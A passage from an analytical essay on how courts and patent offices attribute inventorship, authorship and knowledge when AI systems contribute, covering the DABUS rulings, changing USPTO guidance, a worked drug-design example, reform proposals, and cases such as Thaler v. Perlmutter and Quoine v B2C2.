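The Australian definition of an invention still refers to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which allowed patents for the "true and first inventor". The five judges explain that this once included people who brought somebody else's invention home from abroad, because travel was dangerous and the importer had done the kingdom a service. Patent law therefore once treated some people as inventors even though they had not conceived the invention, a practice that has since died out.

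This example doesn't undermine the judges' broader point that patents reward human endeavour, because importers were human and took risks. But that point is about whom the law wants to encourage, and it would apply to a machine whether or not the machine had ideas. The phrase about the mind is therefore best read as describing what patent law has always assumed. In November 2022, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

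### Naming a person after all

In Germany, Thaler offered the courts four ways to fill in the inventor's name. His first choice was to name DABUS, care of himself. Failing that, he wanted to name nobody. The third option was to name himself but add a sentence to the description of the invention saying that DABUS had created it. The fourth was to name himself with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. *DABUS* (2024), a decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, allowed only the fourth.

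The two versions that name Thaler describe the same man, machine and events. The court's objection to the sentence saying that DABUS created the invention was that it cast doubt on whether Thaler was really the inventor, and German law requires an unambiguous name. The note about prompting treats DABUS as a means that Thaler used, and the patent office can simply ignore it. (The English translation of the decision alternates between "prompted", "induced" and "caused". The verb in the German text from the Bundesgerichtshof (2024) is *veranlasst*, which needn't mean that anybody typed an instruction.)

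The German judges required a human name because an inventor acquires a right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, and a machine can hold neither. Thaler also objected that applicants must tell the truth, so he could not name a human inventor if there wasn't one.

The Federal Court of Justice held that there is always a human inventor. A human contribution counts if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive in itself. The judges left open whether owning the system is enough, or whether somebody has to program it, train it, start the search or choose among the results. They thought applicants would be able to find such a contribution either way because, according to current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence".

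That is one of the few statements in the DABUS rulings about what machines can do. It is probably true, but it proves little, because human inventors also depend on preparation and influence. An engineer who invents a bottle has had teachers and has a manager, but they didn't invent the bottle. Thaler made the same point when he compared DABUS to a student. To show that a person invented something through a machine, one has to know what kind of influence counts, and the judges left that question open.

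They allowed Thaler to be named as the inventor without deciding whether he had the idea for the container. German examiners do not check whether the named inventor is the right one, and anyone who claims to be the real inventor can contest the name separately.

Even if somebody proved that machines have ideas, DABUS could not be an inventor in Germany. But the judges' answer to Thaler depends on a person always having contributed enough to be named as the inventor. If a machine produced an invention with only trivial human help, an applicant would have nobody to name truthfully, and the court would have to find another answer. The relevant evidence is therefore how much people contribute, which is easier to investigate than whether a machine thinks.

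The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, came closer to the question of minds when it rejected DABUS as an inventor in June 2025. It cited the prevailing view among Swiss scholars that developing an invention takes a "geistigen Schöpfungsakt", a mental act of creation. It also cited the country's highest court, which has described inventing as an "intuitive-associative" activity. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht took this to describe a natural person. The description is not a good reason to exclude DABUS in particular, because associating concepts is most of what DABUS does, on Thaler's account. Whether it does so intuitively depends on what intuition is, which the judges didn't discuss.

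They also reported a widespread view that AI systems are not, or not yet, able to recognise problems and develop solutions without a human contribution. They noted that people usually contribute by supplying data, training the system, using it and recognising what it has produced, and that these contributions become harder to identify as systems become more autonomous. The word "yet" (*noch*, which they put in brackets) means that new evidence could overturn this view. The Unique Games proof is already some evidence against it, since no person picked that problem for the model.

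Much of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's argument would still hold given such evidence, because it rests on the wording of the law. Swiss rules require an inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, and a signature from an inventor who does not want to be named. They also allow heirs to inherit the right to a patent. The 1954 Act referred to "the person of the inventor". An amendment in 1976 dropped "person", but the judges found no sign that lawmakers had meant to let anything other than a person be an inventor.

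The Swiss judges did look into how the invention came about. After a public hearing in October 2024, they asked Thaler for more evidence, and he submitted a declaration on how DABUS had produced it. The Swiss patent office argued that merely owning an AI system is not a contribution to an invention. That seems right, since someone could buy the system after it had produced the invention.

In England, Thaler tried to name himself as the inventor on a form, but the accompanying text still credited DABUS, and the High Court ruled against him in 2025. This fits the wording of the Act, which requires applicants to name whoever they believe to be the inventor. The patent office doesn't check statements that are "genuine and plausible", as Kitchin put it, but Thaler's text contradicted his form.

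The English and German results are more similar than they look. The German judges also refused to accept Thaler's name alongside a statement that DABUS had created the invention, but in Germany he had offered an alternative wording without that contradiction. In Britain, Kitchin wrote that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed from the start to be an inventor using a sophisticated tool.

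This gives applicants an incentive to hide a machine's role. An applicant who agrees with Thaler but names a human inventor and doesn't mention the machine will usually pass the formal check. Thaler lost largely because he was open about what he believed. A human name on a patent is therefore weak evidence that a human had the idea.

### One grant and more refusals

South Africa's patent office granted the patent in 2021, with DABUS as inventor. Jones Day calls it the first patent in the world with an AI inventor. The office checks an application's paperwork but doesn't examine its substance, so the grant shows only that the office accepted "DABUS" as the inventor's name on a form. The office gave no reasoned judgment on whether a machine can invent or whether DABUS did.

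When Thaler cited South Africa's grant in his American case, the Federal Circuit replied that South Africa's patent office had not been interpreting the American Patent Act. Foreign refusals don't interpret that Act either. New Zealand's High Court ruled against Thaler in March 2023. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did the same in January 2025, holding that under Japanese law the right to a patent arises only from a natural person's invention. His appeal in India is pending.

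The German judges observed that courts have "almost uniformly" rejected AI inventors. Those courts were mostly interpreting similar statutes, written when everybody assumed that inventors were human, rather than examining whether the machine had ideas. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what the statutes mean, but almost no evidence of what machines can do.

### Facts that nobody had to prove

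The cases reveal little about DABUS partly because Thaler's opponents did not dispute his story. In the United States, the patent office did not challenge his account, so the judges had to work from it. In Britain, the patent office could not question the truth of his factual claims. In Australia, the two sides agreed on a list of facts in advance, including that the invention was DABUS's output and that Thaler was not the inventor.

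Agreeing on this fact made sense for both sides. The patent offices could win on the meaning of a statute without paying experts to analyse a neural network. Thaler wanted a ruling on AI-generated inventions, and he could not get one if the court decided that he was the inventor. But parties can agree on a fact for a lawsuit without testing it, so their agreement doesn't show that it is true.

The Australian appeal judges were uneasy about this. They pointed out that Beach's explanation of neural networks was almost entirely outside the evidence, and so was the passage from Thaler on how DABUS forms ideas. The Australian patent office had made this a separate ground of appeal, which the judges did not need to decide. They also noted that whether somebody is an inventor is a question of law, which the two sides can't settle by agreement. In their view, whether the application had a human inventor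 "remains undecided". If anybody had explored the question, it might have mattered that Thaler owned the computer DABUS ran on and the copyright in its code, and that he paid the running costs. The judges didn't say that paying those costs would make him an inventor, and it is not obvious why it would.

Because of these concessions, nobody can cite the cases as proof that a machine has invented something. The judges accepted DABUS's role only for the sake of argument, as judges do when a claim makes no difference to the result, though its supporters sometimes point to that acceptance. The cases also do not show that machines fail the test for conception. No judge asked whether any chain of concepts in DABUS specified a wall of constant thickness, or whether the machine recognised what was new about it. An American court would ask equivalent questions, among others, about a human inventor.

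Thaler lost in Washington, London and Munich, where the EPO's Board of Appeal sat, even though nobody disputed that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself, so a more capable machine would not have helped him in those cases. The drinks company's agent would fail as a named inventor for the same reasons as DABUS.

A dispute over a valuable patent could produce much better evidence of whether a human or a machine conceived the invention. In the United States, naming the wrong inventor can make a patent invalid, so a company accused of infringement has a strong reason to question whether the named human conceived the invention. Its lawyers could demand the prompts, logs and drafts, which neither side had much reason to request in the DABUS cases.

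## Inventions made with AI: which human conceived them, and should the rule change?

Under the DABUS rulings, an American patent must name a human inventor. The rulings leave open how much of the invention that human must have thought of when an AI system supplied the rest. This question matters more to most companies than DABUS did, because many of their researchers use AI but few companies want to name it as an inventor. The US patent office has given two rather different answers in less than two years.

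### Two sets of guidance

The USPTO (2024) gave its first answer in guidance dated 13 February 2024. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye. Courts use this test to decide whether somebody who worked with others counts as a joint inventor. Under the Pannu factors, each joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
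- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The mention of reduction to practice covers cases like *Amgen*, in which only a successful experiment completes the idea. Building somebody else's finished invention still does not make a person an inventor.

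The patent office applied these factors to a person working alone with an AI system, even though the system could not be named as an inventor. The person had to contribute significantly to every claim, and examiners were to reject any claim without a significant human contribution. The office also said that giving an AI system a problem to solve might not be enough, but that a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution could be. Merely recognising the output as an invention did not necessarily make someone an inventor, but changing it significantly might. A person who built or trained a system for a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produced, but owning or overseeing the system did not make someone an inventor.

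The office also accepted that an AI system may do things that "could constitute inventorship" if a human did them, and wrote that the Thaler rulings did not recognise any limit on what AI can do.

On 28 November 2025, under a new director, John Squires, the USPTO withdrew the whole document. The office now uses the Pannu factors only to assess joint inventorship between humans. When one person works with AI, there is "no joint inventorship question to analyze", and the examiner applies the ordinary test of whether that person conceived the invention. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the human who conceived the invention.

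The case law had not changed in between. Rich and Borella, writing on the site Patent Docs, attribute the revision to a change of administration. They compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but referees enforce them differently. Squires wants examiners to grant patents more readily, and the office generally presumes that the named inventors are correct.

On paper, though, the new test is stricter for a sole inventor. Under the 2024 approach, a researcher who had thought of half the features in a claim might have qualified, because half is a significant contribution. The 2025 guidance applies the ordinary test, which requires a sole inventor to have had every feature in mind. Rich and Borella therefore warn that inventors may have to show in court that they conceived each element themselves. The guidance is generous mainly because examiners are unlikely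 to ask whether they did.

Under its rule on foreign applications, if an application abroad names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the American version must list only the person, though the claims can stay the same. Strangely, the person then becomes the sole inventor in the United States without having conceived anything more.

### If the machine had the idea, what did the human conceive?

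The words "generate ideas" create a problem for the patent office. Suppose an AI system produces a complete new design, and its user reads and understands it. If the system generated the idea, the user learned it from the system, and it is hard to see how she also conceived it. Calling the system a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention" doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that a human conceived the invention.

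The office relies on *Shatterproof Glass v. Libbey-Owens Ford* (1985), where the Federal Circuit said inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others". The office ends the quotation there in its 2025 guidance, but in 2024 it quoted more of the sentence, which describes an inventor who uses this help "in the process of perfecting" an invention. Someone perfecting an invention already has one, so the case gives little support to a user who started with nothing.

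*O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853) is more helpful. Samuel Morse had consulted scientists while he developed the telegraph. The US Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether an inventor got his information "from books, or from conversation with men skilled in the science". Someone can therefore learn even essential facts from another person and still be the inventor. But Morse used what he learned to design the telegraph himself. If a scientist had handed him the finished design, he would have been like the engineer who copied her colleague's notebook.

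*Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997), which quotes the Morse ruling, draws roughly the same line. Two doctors were developing a balloon catheter for opening blocked arteries. An engineer named Hess suggested a plastic tubing and showed them how to shape it. The Federal Circuit held that Hess was not a joint inventor, because he had only explained existing products and techniques. An AI system's contribution resembles Hess's when it recommends a solvent to a chemist, but is much greater when it generates a new molecule for her.

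Another argument for the user is that she conceives the invention by recognising it. Under *Silvestri*, the first person to recognise a new crystal can patent it even if somebody else had already made it without noticing. If an AI system is only a tool, its output resembles that crystal, and the user who recognises what it is has the first idea of it. The Swiss judges in the DABUS case also listed recognising the output among the usual human contributions. However, the 2024 guidance cites *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), where the Federal Circuit found that someone who derives an invention from another inventor does not conceive it by appreciating it.

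Whether recognition is enough therefore seems to depend on whether the machine had an idea, a question the American judges avoided in *Thaler v. Vidal*. They could avoid it again by holding that only a human idea counts as an earlier conception, which would make the first human to understand the output the inventor. This rule would be easy to apply, but if the system emailed its design to a whole department, inventorship would depend on who happened to read and understand the message first.

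### One drug, four ways of using the machine

The patent office published a worked example with its 2024 guidance, but has since withdrawn the guidance and no longer offers the example. USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer* describes Marisa, a professor who wants a drug for prostate cancer. Some prostate cancers depend on a mutated form of the androgen receptor, the protein through which male hormones act on cells. A good drug would bind to the mutated form but not the normal one, because binding to the normal one is associated with more side effects. An AI model scores about 20,000 compounds from 0 to 1 on how strongly it predicts each will bind to the mutated receptor, and Marisa takes the six that score above 0.67 to the laboratory.

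The effect of the legal test is easier to see if the claim stays fixed and only Marisa's part in the work changes. Suppose the claim covers one new compound, defined by its structural formula, and her AI system can design molecules as well as score them. To conceive a compound, a chemist needs to know its structure and a way to make it.

Marisa types that she wants a prostate cancer drug with few side effects, and the system returns a structure and a recipe. Before reading the answer, she had only a general goal, which is not a conception under either set of guidance. Afterwards she has a complete picture of the compound, but she got it from the output. Her claim to be the inventor would probably have failed in 2024, and under the ordinary test it should still fail, unless recognition is enough for conception. In practice, an examiner would probably never find out that the system produced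 the compound, because the application would name Marisa as the inventor.

In a detailed prompt, Marisa specifies which part of the mutated receptor the molecule should bind to, fixes the molecule's core, and leaves two positions on it open. If there are 50 possible chemical groups for each position, her prompt allows 50 × 50 = 2,500 compounds. She has conceived this family of compounds and might be able to claim it. But the actual claim covers only one member, which the system found. If any competent chemist could have found it by routine testing, Marisa can argue that completing the invention took only ordinary skill. If the 2,500 compounds behave unpredictably, she is closer to Fritsch, who knew what the erythropoietin gene did but couldn't identify it. The 2024 guidance was more favorable to her, since a prompt like this could be a significant contribution in itself.

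Selection is harder to judge. Suppose the system proposes 200 compounds and Marisa picks the claimed one. If she picks the one with the highest score, a spreadsheet could have made the same choice. In the patent office's example, her colleague Raghu ran the scoring model and sorted the results, but he was not an inventor because he had used only the normal skill of his trade. If Marisa instead passes over the higher-scoring compounds and picks number 140 because she notices that one end of it would collide with the normal receptor but not the mutated one, she has had a real insight that the system missed.

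The insight concerns why the compound is worth choosing, but under the AZT ruling an inventor's reasons for choosing a compound are irrelevant to conception. This claim covers the compound itself, whose structure was already in the system's list. If it instead covered the use of a known compound against prostate cancer, choosing the compound would be most of the invention, as it was with AZT.

Marisa could cite *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a case about antibodies that help the immune system attack tumours. Gordon Freeman became a joint inventor partly because he picked out a sequence with an automated database search. But he also ran the experiments that showed which tumours carried the relevant protein, and the search tool did not propose a treatment.

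Humans have the strongest case for being inventors when they test what the AI produced and then redesign it. In the patent office's example, Marisa's colleague Naz makes the six compounds and finds that the most promising one also binds to the normal receptor. Marisa and Naz see from the shape of the mutated receptor that changing the compound's structure could help, and through a series of experiments they find a version that binds more selectively. If the claim covers this modified compound, they were its inventors under the 2024 guidance and very likely are under the ordinary test too, because they know its structure and how to make it, and the model's output did not include it.

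Some doubt remains even here. The model in that example only scored compounds from existing datasets. If an AI system had designed the starting compound that morning, most of the claimed structure would have come from the system. A human chemist who had given Marisa the same compound might well be a joint inventor. Under the 2025 guidance, examiners have no reason to raise joint inventorship when the contributor is an AI system.

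In another version of the example, Raghu builds a system to redesign molecules for this purpose. Marisa chooses five properties that affect whether a drug is usable, including how the body absorbs it and how toxic it is, and combines them into one score for the system to maximise. The system produces a new compound. In 2024 the patent office counted Raghu and Marisa as inventors of the compound because they had built the system for this specific problem. Lauren, who had trained the scoring model for general use, was not an inventor.

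That result is hard to reach under the ordinary test, because nobody knew the compound's structure until the system produced it, and building a machine that finds answers is different from having the answer. Thaler would have struggled even under the 2024 version, since on his account nobody built DABUS for any particular problem. Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* makes the related complaint that the current guidance works for one person with a tool but doesn't account for differences between AI models. People still have to think of the compound when a model only scores known ones, whereas a generative model supplies the compound itself.

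Real projects mix these levels. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported using generative models to design antibiotics from scratch. The models produced nearly 30 million candidates, and after filtering, 22 went forward for synthesis and testing. One of them, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers set the goal and the criteria, but they didn't know DN1's structure until a model generated it. Their contribution falls somewhere between a detailed prompt and selection, the two levels where the test's answer is least clear.

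### A missing inventor can sink a patent

Naming the wrong inventors on a patent became riskier on 2 April 2026, when the Federal Circuit decided *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) describes the case, which concerned two patents on cable railings. Fortress sued Digger for infringement in January 2021. During the lawsuit, it emerged that two employees of a company that handled quality control for Fortress had contributed to the designs. Fortress added one, Alfonso Lin, to a patent but couldn't find the other, Hua-Ping Huang.

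American law allows a court to correct a patent's list of inventors only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress argued that Huang didn't count as concerned, because being named an inventor could only benefit him. Judge Lourie, who had dissented over the sixth AZT patent, answered that nobody knew whether it would benefit him and that the statute required notice anyway. Since no court could correct the list, both patents were invalid. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that this ended the lawsuit. Fortress filed a further petition with the court on 4 May (Fortress Iron, 2026).

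Some patent lawyers fear that AI will lead to many more patents like these. They reason that if an AI system contributed to the conception, it is a joint inventor missing from the patent, and nobody can add it.

*Fortress Iron* requires a patent to name every inventor, but under *Thaler v. Vidal* an AI system is not an inventor, so leaving it out does not break this rule. The patent is in danger if the system supplied a feature that none of the named humans thought of, because together they must have conceived everything in each claim. The owner cannot fix this by adding an inventor, since no other human conceived the feature. The patent office warned in 2024 that applicants cannot correct the inventorship if no human contributed significantly. Whether courts will invalidate such patents depends largely on whether recognising the system's output counts as conceiving the feature.

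A challenger would still have to prove the gap by clear and convincing evidence, the standard courts require to invalidate a patent. Rich and Borella advise researchers to sketch or describe their own idea before they turn to an AI tool, to record any changes they make to its designs, and to keep their prompts and the tool's replies. This is good advice for somebody who did most of the thinking, but the same records would be the best evidence against Marisa, who had only a one-line goal. Besides finding her patent invalid, a court could refuse to enforce it if somebody deliberately misrepresented who invented it.

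No court appears to have ruled yet on how much a human must contribute to an AI-assisted invention to count as its inventor. In *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) describe this lack of case law as the main obstacle to answering the question. They propose a deliberate experiment in which companies, universities and patent offices would select AI-assisted inventions and use them to obtain decisions. Thaler's applications were also an experiment, but he denied having contributed anything, so they couldn't test how much human contribution is enough.

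The absence of rulings is weak evidence of how safe these patents are, because disputes take years to reach a ruling. *Fortress Iron* took more than five years to get from the first complaint to the appeal ruling, and a patent application is usually pending for a couple of years before anyone can sue over it. Investors have to guess in the meantime, and Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, recommends that they treat uncertainty about who contributed what as a separate risk and price it into AI-assisted inventions.

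### Should the rule change?

The proposals for reform differ mainly over an invention like Marisa's compound when the system supplied everything except the goal.

Ryan Abbott, who led Thaler's legal team, would name the machine as the inventor and give the patent to the machine's owner. The public record would then be accurate, without anyone pretending that Marisa had the idea. But ownership is more complicated now than it was with DABUS, which Thaler built, owned and ran himself. Marisa probably rents access to a model that belongs to a large company. Under Abbott's rule, that company would get the patent on her drug, along with those on its other customers' inventions, unless a contract provides otherwise. Giving the patent to the user instead would require a justification other than owning the machine.

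#### An extension of the user's mind

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, would still require inventors to be human but would widen the meaning of conception. He argues that an AI system can act as an extension of its user's mind, so that an idea the system expresses first counts as one the user formed. On this view, Marisa conceived the compound using both her brain and the software.

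This resembles a thesis that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as somebody else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the address is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, because the notebook entry does the job of a memory. They pointed out that Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He had also consciously accepted its contents in the past, though they were less sure that a belief requires this.

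Marisa's compound fits this description badly. Otto's notebook holds information he already had, but Marisa had never seen the structure before the AI system gave it to her. She also shouldn't trust it automatically, since her next step is to test it. The analogy works better for an agent's saved notes, or for a system that has stored months of Marisa's own hypotheses and combines them.

The main objection to the proposal is that if whatever the system produces is the user's own idea, then anybody who types a general goal conceives the answer, and the distinction between a goal and a solution disappears. The same model also serves many people. If two of them enter the same prompt and receive the same compound, the model has to be an extension of both their minds at once. Nobody thinks that a gifted research assistant is an extension of the professor's mind, however closely they work together.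 Blaszczyk's objection to constructive conception, that the law should not treat people as having had ideas they never had, also applies here.

#### Credit for directing the work

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that after a long exchange between a researcher and an AI agent, it is often impossible to tell reliably which ideas came from which of them. The agent's behaviour is partly random, develops along with the user's inputs and adapts to new contexts. They would therefore treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when allocating rights, without claiming that people and machines are morally equal. The inventors would be the people who directed the work, checked the result and reduced it to practice, even if the crucial insight came from the AI system. Applicants would have to disclose the system's role and explain how to reproduce the invention.

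Mukherjee and Chang accept that this would take new legislation. German law is already fairly close to it, since a human contribution can count there even if it is not inventive in itself. Mukherjee and Chang also concede that cheap, predictable AI inventions could steer research away from riskier work.

Under their test, people get credit for something other than having the idea. The NIH scientists who showed that AZT worked against HIV did essential, expert work but were not inventors. Some contributions are also easy enough to separate. If Marisa's compound first appears in the system's reply to a one-line request, the log shows where it came from. Mukherjee and Chang object that logs record what goes into a system and what comes out, but not how it adapts in between. That objection is fair when a person and a system have spent a month revising each other's work, but it hardly matters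 for a single prompt.

They suggest that researchers could estimate the two shares statistically, for example with Shapley values. A Shapley value is the amount that a participant adds to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. Suppose that neither Marisa nor the system would have produced the compound alone. Whoever joins first then adds nothing, and whoever joins last adds everything, so each of them gets

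(0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2.

Marisa gets half whether she wrote a page of chemical constraints or one sentence. The calculation shows that both contributors were necessary to cause the result, but a court can't determine from that who had the idea.

#### Filing without an inventor

Another proposal from 2026 would let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, and abolish the declaration that inventors sign. This would remove the problem in *Fortress Iron*, because a patent could no longer fail for omitting a contributor. The public would still receive a description of the invention.

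However, the proposal depends on knowing who the owner is. If Marisa's university, the company that runs the model and a hospital that supplied data all claim to own the compound, a rule that the owner may file doesn't settle which of them can. Congress would need a new rule about first ownership, which now starts with the inventor. Human inventors would also lose something, because employees could no longer expect to be named on patents that used their ideas, and people whose ideas were stolen would find the theft harder to trace.

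#### Dividing up the inventor's roles

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz would separate the roles that the law now combines in one inventor. An inventor is usually the source of the idea, the first owner of the rights, the person credited in the public record and the person who vouches for the application. A single candidate doesn't need to fill all of these roles. In Marisa's case, the record could mention the AI system as the source of the structure, while Marisa signs the application and her university holds the patent.

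This option suits the facts better than any rule that has to find one inventor, because having an idea, deserving credit and holding rights can easily fall to different parties. It is also the most complicated option. Each role would need its own test, and lawmakers would have to decide again which role carries the first claim to the patent. If they chose the source of the idea, they would face the original problem again whenever that source was a machine.

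#### Keeping the rule

Dan Burk, a law professor, is among those who would leave the rule alone. If a human conceived the invention with AI's help, existing law already covers it. If no human did, nobody gets a patent and everybody may use the invention. That is a reasonable outcome if machines make inventing cheap, because a monopoly is a heavy burden on the public in return for something that cost a few dollars in computing. The patent office gave a similar reason in 2024, saying it wanted to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

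Drugs are the hardest case for this view. Designing Marisa's compound may cost very little, but testing it in patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may not pay for trials if competitors can copy the result. US law reduces this risk by protecting a new drug, patented or not, for five years against generic versions that rely on its trial data. Congress could lengthen that period if it is too short. That would reward companies for running the trials, which people still have to do, without anyone having to decide who or what thought of the molecule.

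The rule also tempts applicants to name a human who conceived nothing, and the 2025 guidance increases the temptation. The case for keeping the human requirement would be stronger if applicants had to disclose what the AI system contributed, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest. Without disclosure, a researcher's claim to inventorship is easier to challenge if she keeps her logs than if she deletes them.

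## How law and other institutions attribute mental states to AI

The judges in the DABUS cases mostly based their decisions on legal status, left open whether machines can think, and expected applicants to name a human inventor. But inventorship has unusual rules, so patent law may be a poor guide to how the law treats a machine that paints a picture, makes a disastrous trade or helps cause an injury. In those areas, courts and lawmakers have been just as keen to find a responsible human and much more willing to say that machines have no minds.

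### The author of a picture

In 2019 Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI as a Tool, not a Legal Actor*.

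The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. Its provisions treat them as able to own property and sign documents, and as having lifespans, heirs, and a nationality or a home. They also treat authors as having intentions, since a joint work is defined as one whose authors intend to merge their contributions. On intention, Millett wrote that "machines lack minds and do not intend anything".

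This is much blunter than anything Stark wrote about DABUS. Millett cited no evidence for it and didn't need any to reach her result. She added that none of these attributes is necessary for being an author. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that copyright protected, although the law barred them from owning the copyright. She concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human, and most of her argument would hold even if someone proved that a machine has intentions. The point about intention is weak anyway, because the definition covers only joint works, and someone who writes a poem alone needn't intend to merge it with anything.

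Millett also relied on how people understood computers when Congress passed the Act in 1976. A commission Congress had set up reported two years later that a computer is an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and does only what somebody directs it to do. The report is good evidence of what lawmakers had in mind, but it is badly out of date as a description of the drinks company's agent, which deepened the pits without anybody telling it to.

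Millett seems to have expected machines to become more capable. She mentioned Data, the *Star Trek* android with intelligence comparable to a human's, and wrote that there would be "time enough" for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines. Even Data would apparently need new legislation to become an author, which suggests that the decision didn't depend on whether the machine had a mind.

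People can still hold copyright in what they make with AI if a human is the author. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the D.C. Circuit to consider it.

Baker Botts finds the same theme in trademark law, where a court applied the usual tests to an AI-generated copy of a person's voice. That case is weaker evidence because nobody in it claimed rights for a machine.

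### A trading program and the man who wrote it

In April 2017, a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading company, sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times the market price. The buyers were two customers of Quoine, a Singapore exchange, and neither knew they were buying.

Quoine had changed some passwords on 13 April and forgotten to update its own trading program, which then stopped receiving prices from other exchanges. As a result, orders on the platform thinned out. On 19 April the platform's software calculated that the two customers, who had borrowed ether, might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from B2C2's program. Maxime Boonen, who designed that program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092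 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence applies only if the other side knew about the mistake, or had reason to know about it and behaved badly. But no human on either side was aware of the trades until they had happened.

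Simon Thorley, the trial judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), therefore had to decide whose knowledge mattered. He compared the program to a kitchen blender, reasoning that it had no mind of its own and did only what somebody had programmed it to do. The relevant knowledge for a blender is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on, but for a trading program it is the programmer's, because whoever starts the program may not know how it will trade. Thorley therefore examined what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the code.

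In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that what the programmer knew when he wrote the code mattered. They also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Otherwise somebody could discover a mistake, leave the program running to exploit it, and rely on his earlier innocence. The majority asked whether Boonen, who wrote B2C2's code, had done so knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and meaning to profit from it. They found that he hadn't, and the trades stood. He wanted the program always to have a price to work from, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests that he hadn't planned to exploit a mistake.

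This is close to how patent judges use notebooks and emails to work out what an inventor had in mind. But it requires a human who settled the relevant point in advance. Both Singapore courts stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Thorley expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

He also quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who had imagined a factory staffed entirely by robots, making a product that infringes a patent only if the manufacturer makes it for a particular purpose. Courts know how to find the governing mind of a corporation, Briggs wrote, and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". Briggs may have meant the mind of some human in charge of the robots, but he plainly thought the question of purpose would remain even if the factory were automated.

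Determinism is a poor test of whether a programmer's state of mind can substitute for a machine's. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* applies Thorley's phrase to any algorithm whose output may vary for the same input, but varying output doesn't imply a mind, since a roulette wheel's output varies too. A language model supplied with the same random numbers should give the same answer each time, even though no programmer chose that answer. Boonen's knowledge was a good substitute because he had picked the price, whereas nobody at an AI company picks the prices that a language-model agent will offer.

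Lord Mance, who dissented, proposed a test that would work better for such agents. According to a Singapore Law Review article, *algorithmic contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. The court would not have to find that the programmer foresaw the mistake or that the machine knew of it, but traders would be less sure that a completed trade is final.

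### How a company knows things

Courts had to decide what a company knows long before trading programs existed. They do this by attribution, a legal rule that treats one party's act or state of mind as another's.

In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers had secretly used their company's authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm. The law there required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they had it. The company's directors were unaware of the purchase, but the Privy Council in London held that the company knew because the managers did. It reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid the duty by keeping its board uninformed. Lord Hoffmann, who later defined "inventor" for British patent law in *Yeda*, wrote that there is no such thing as the company itself, only rules about whose acts and thoughts count as its own.

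American courts have sometimes gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeals court accepted that jurors could add together what different employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank counted as knowing both. Under this approach, a bank can know something in law that no single employee knows, although each piece of that knowledge still comes from a person.

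Attributing beliefs to a company can also give it rights. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court allowed a chain of craft shops to refuse, on religious grounds, to cover certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The beliefs were those of the family that owned the chain.

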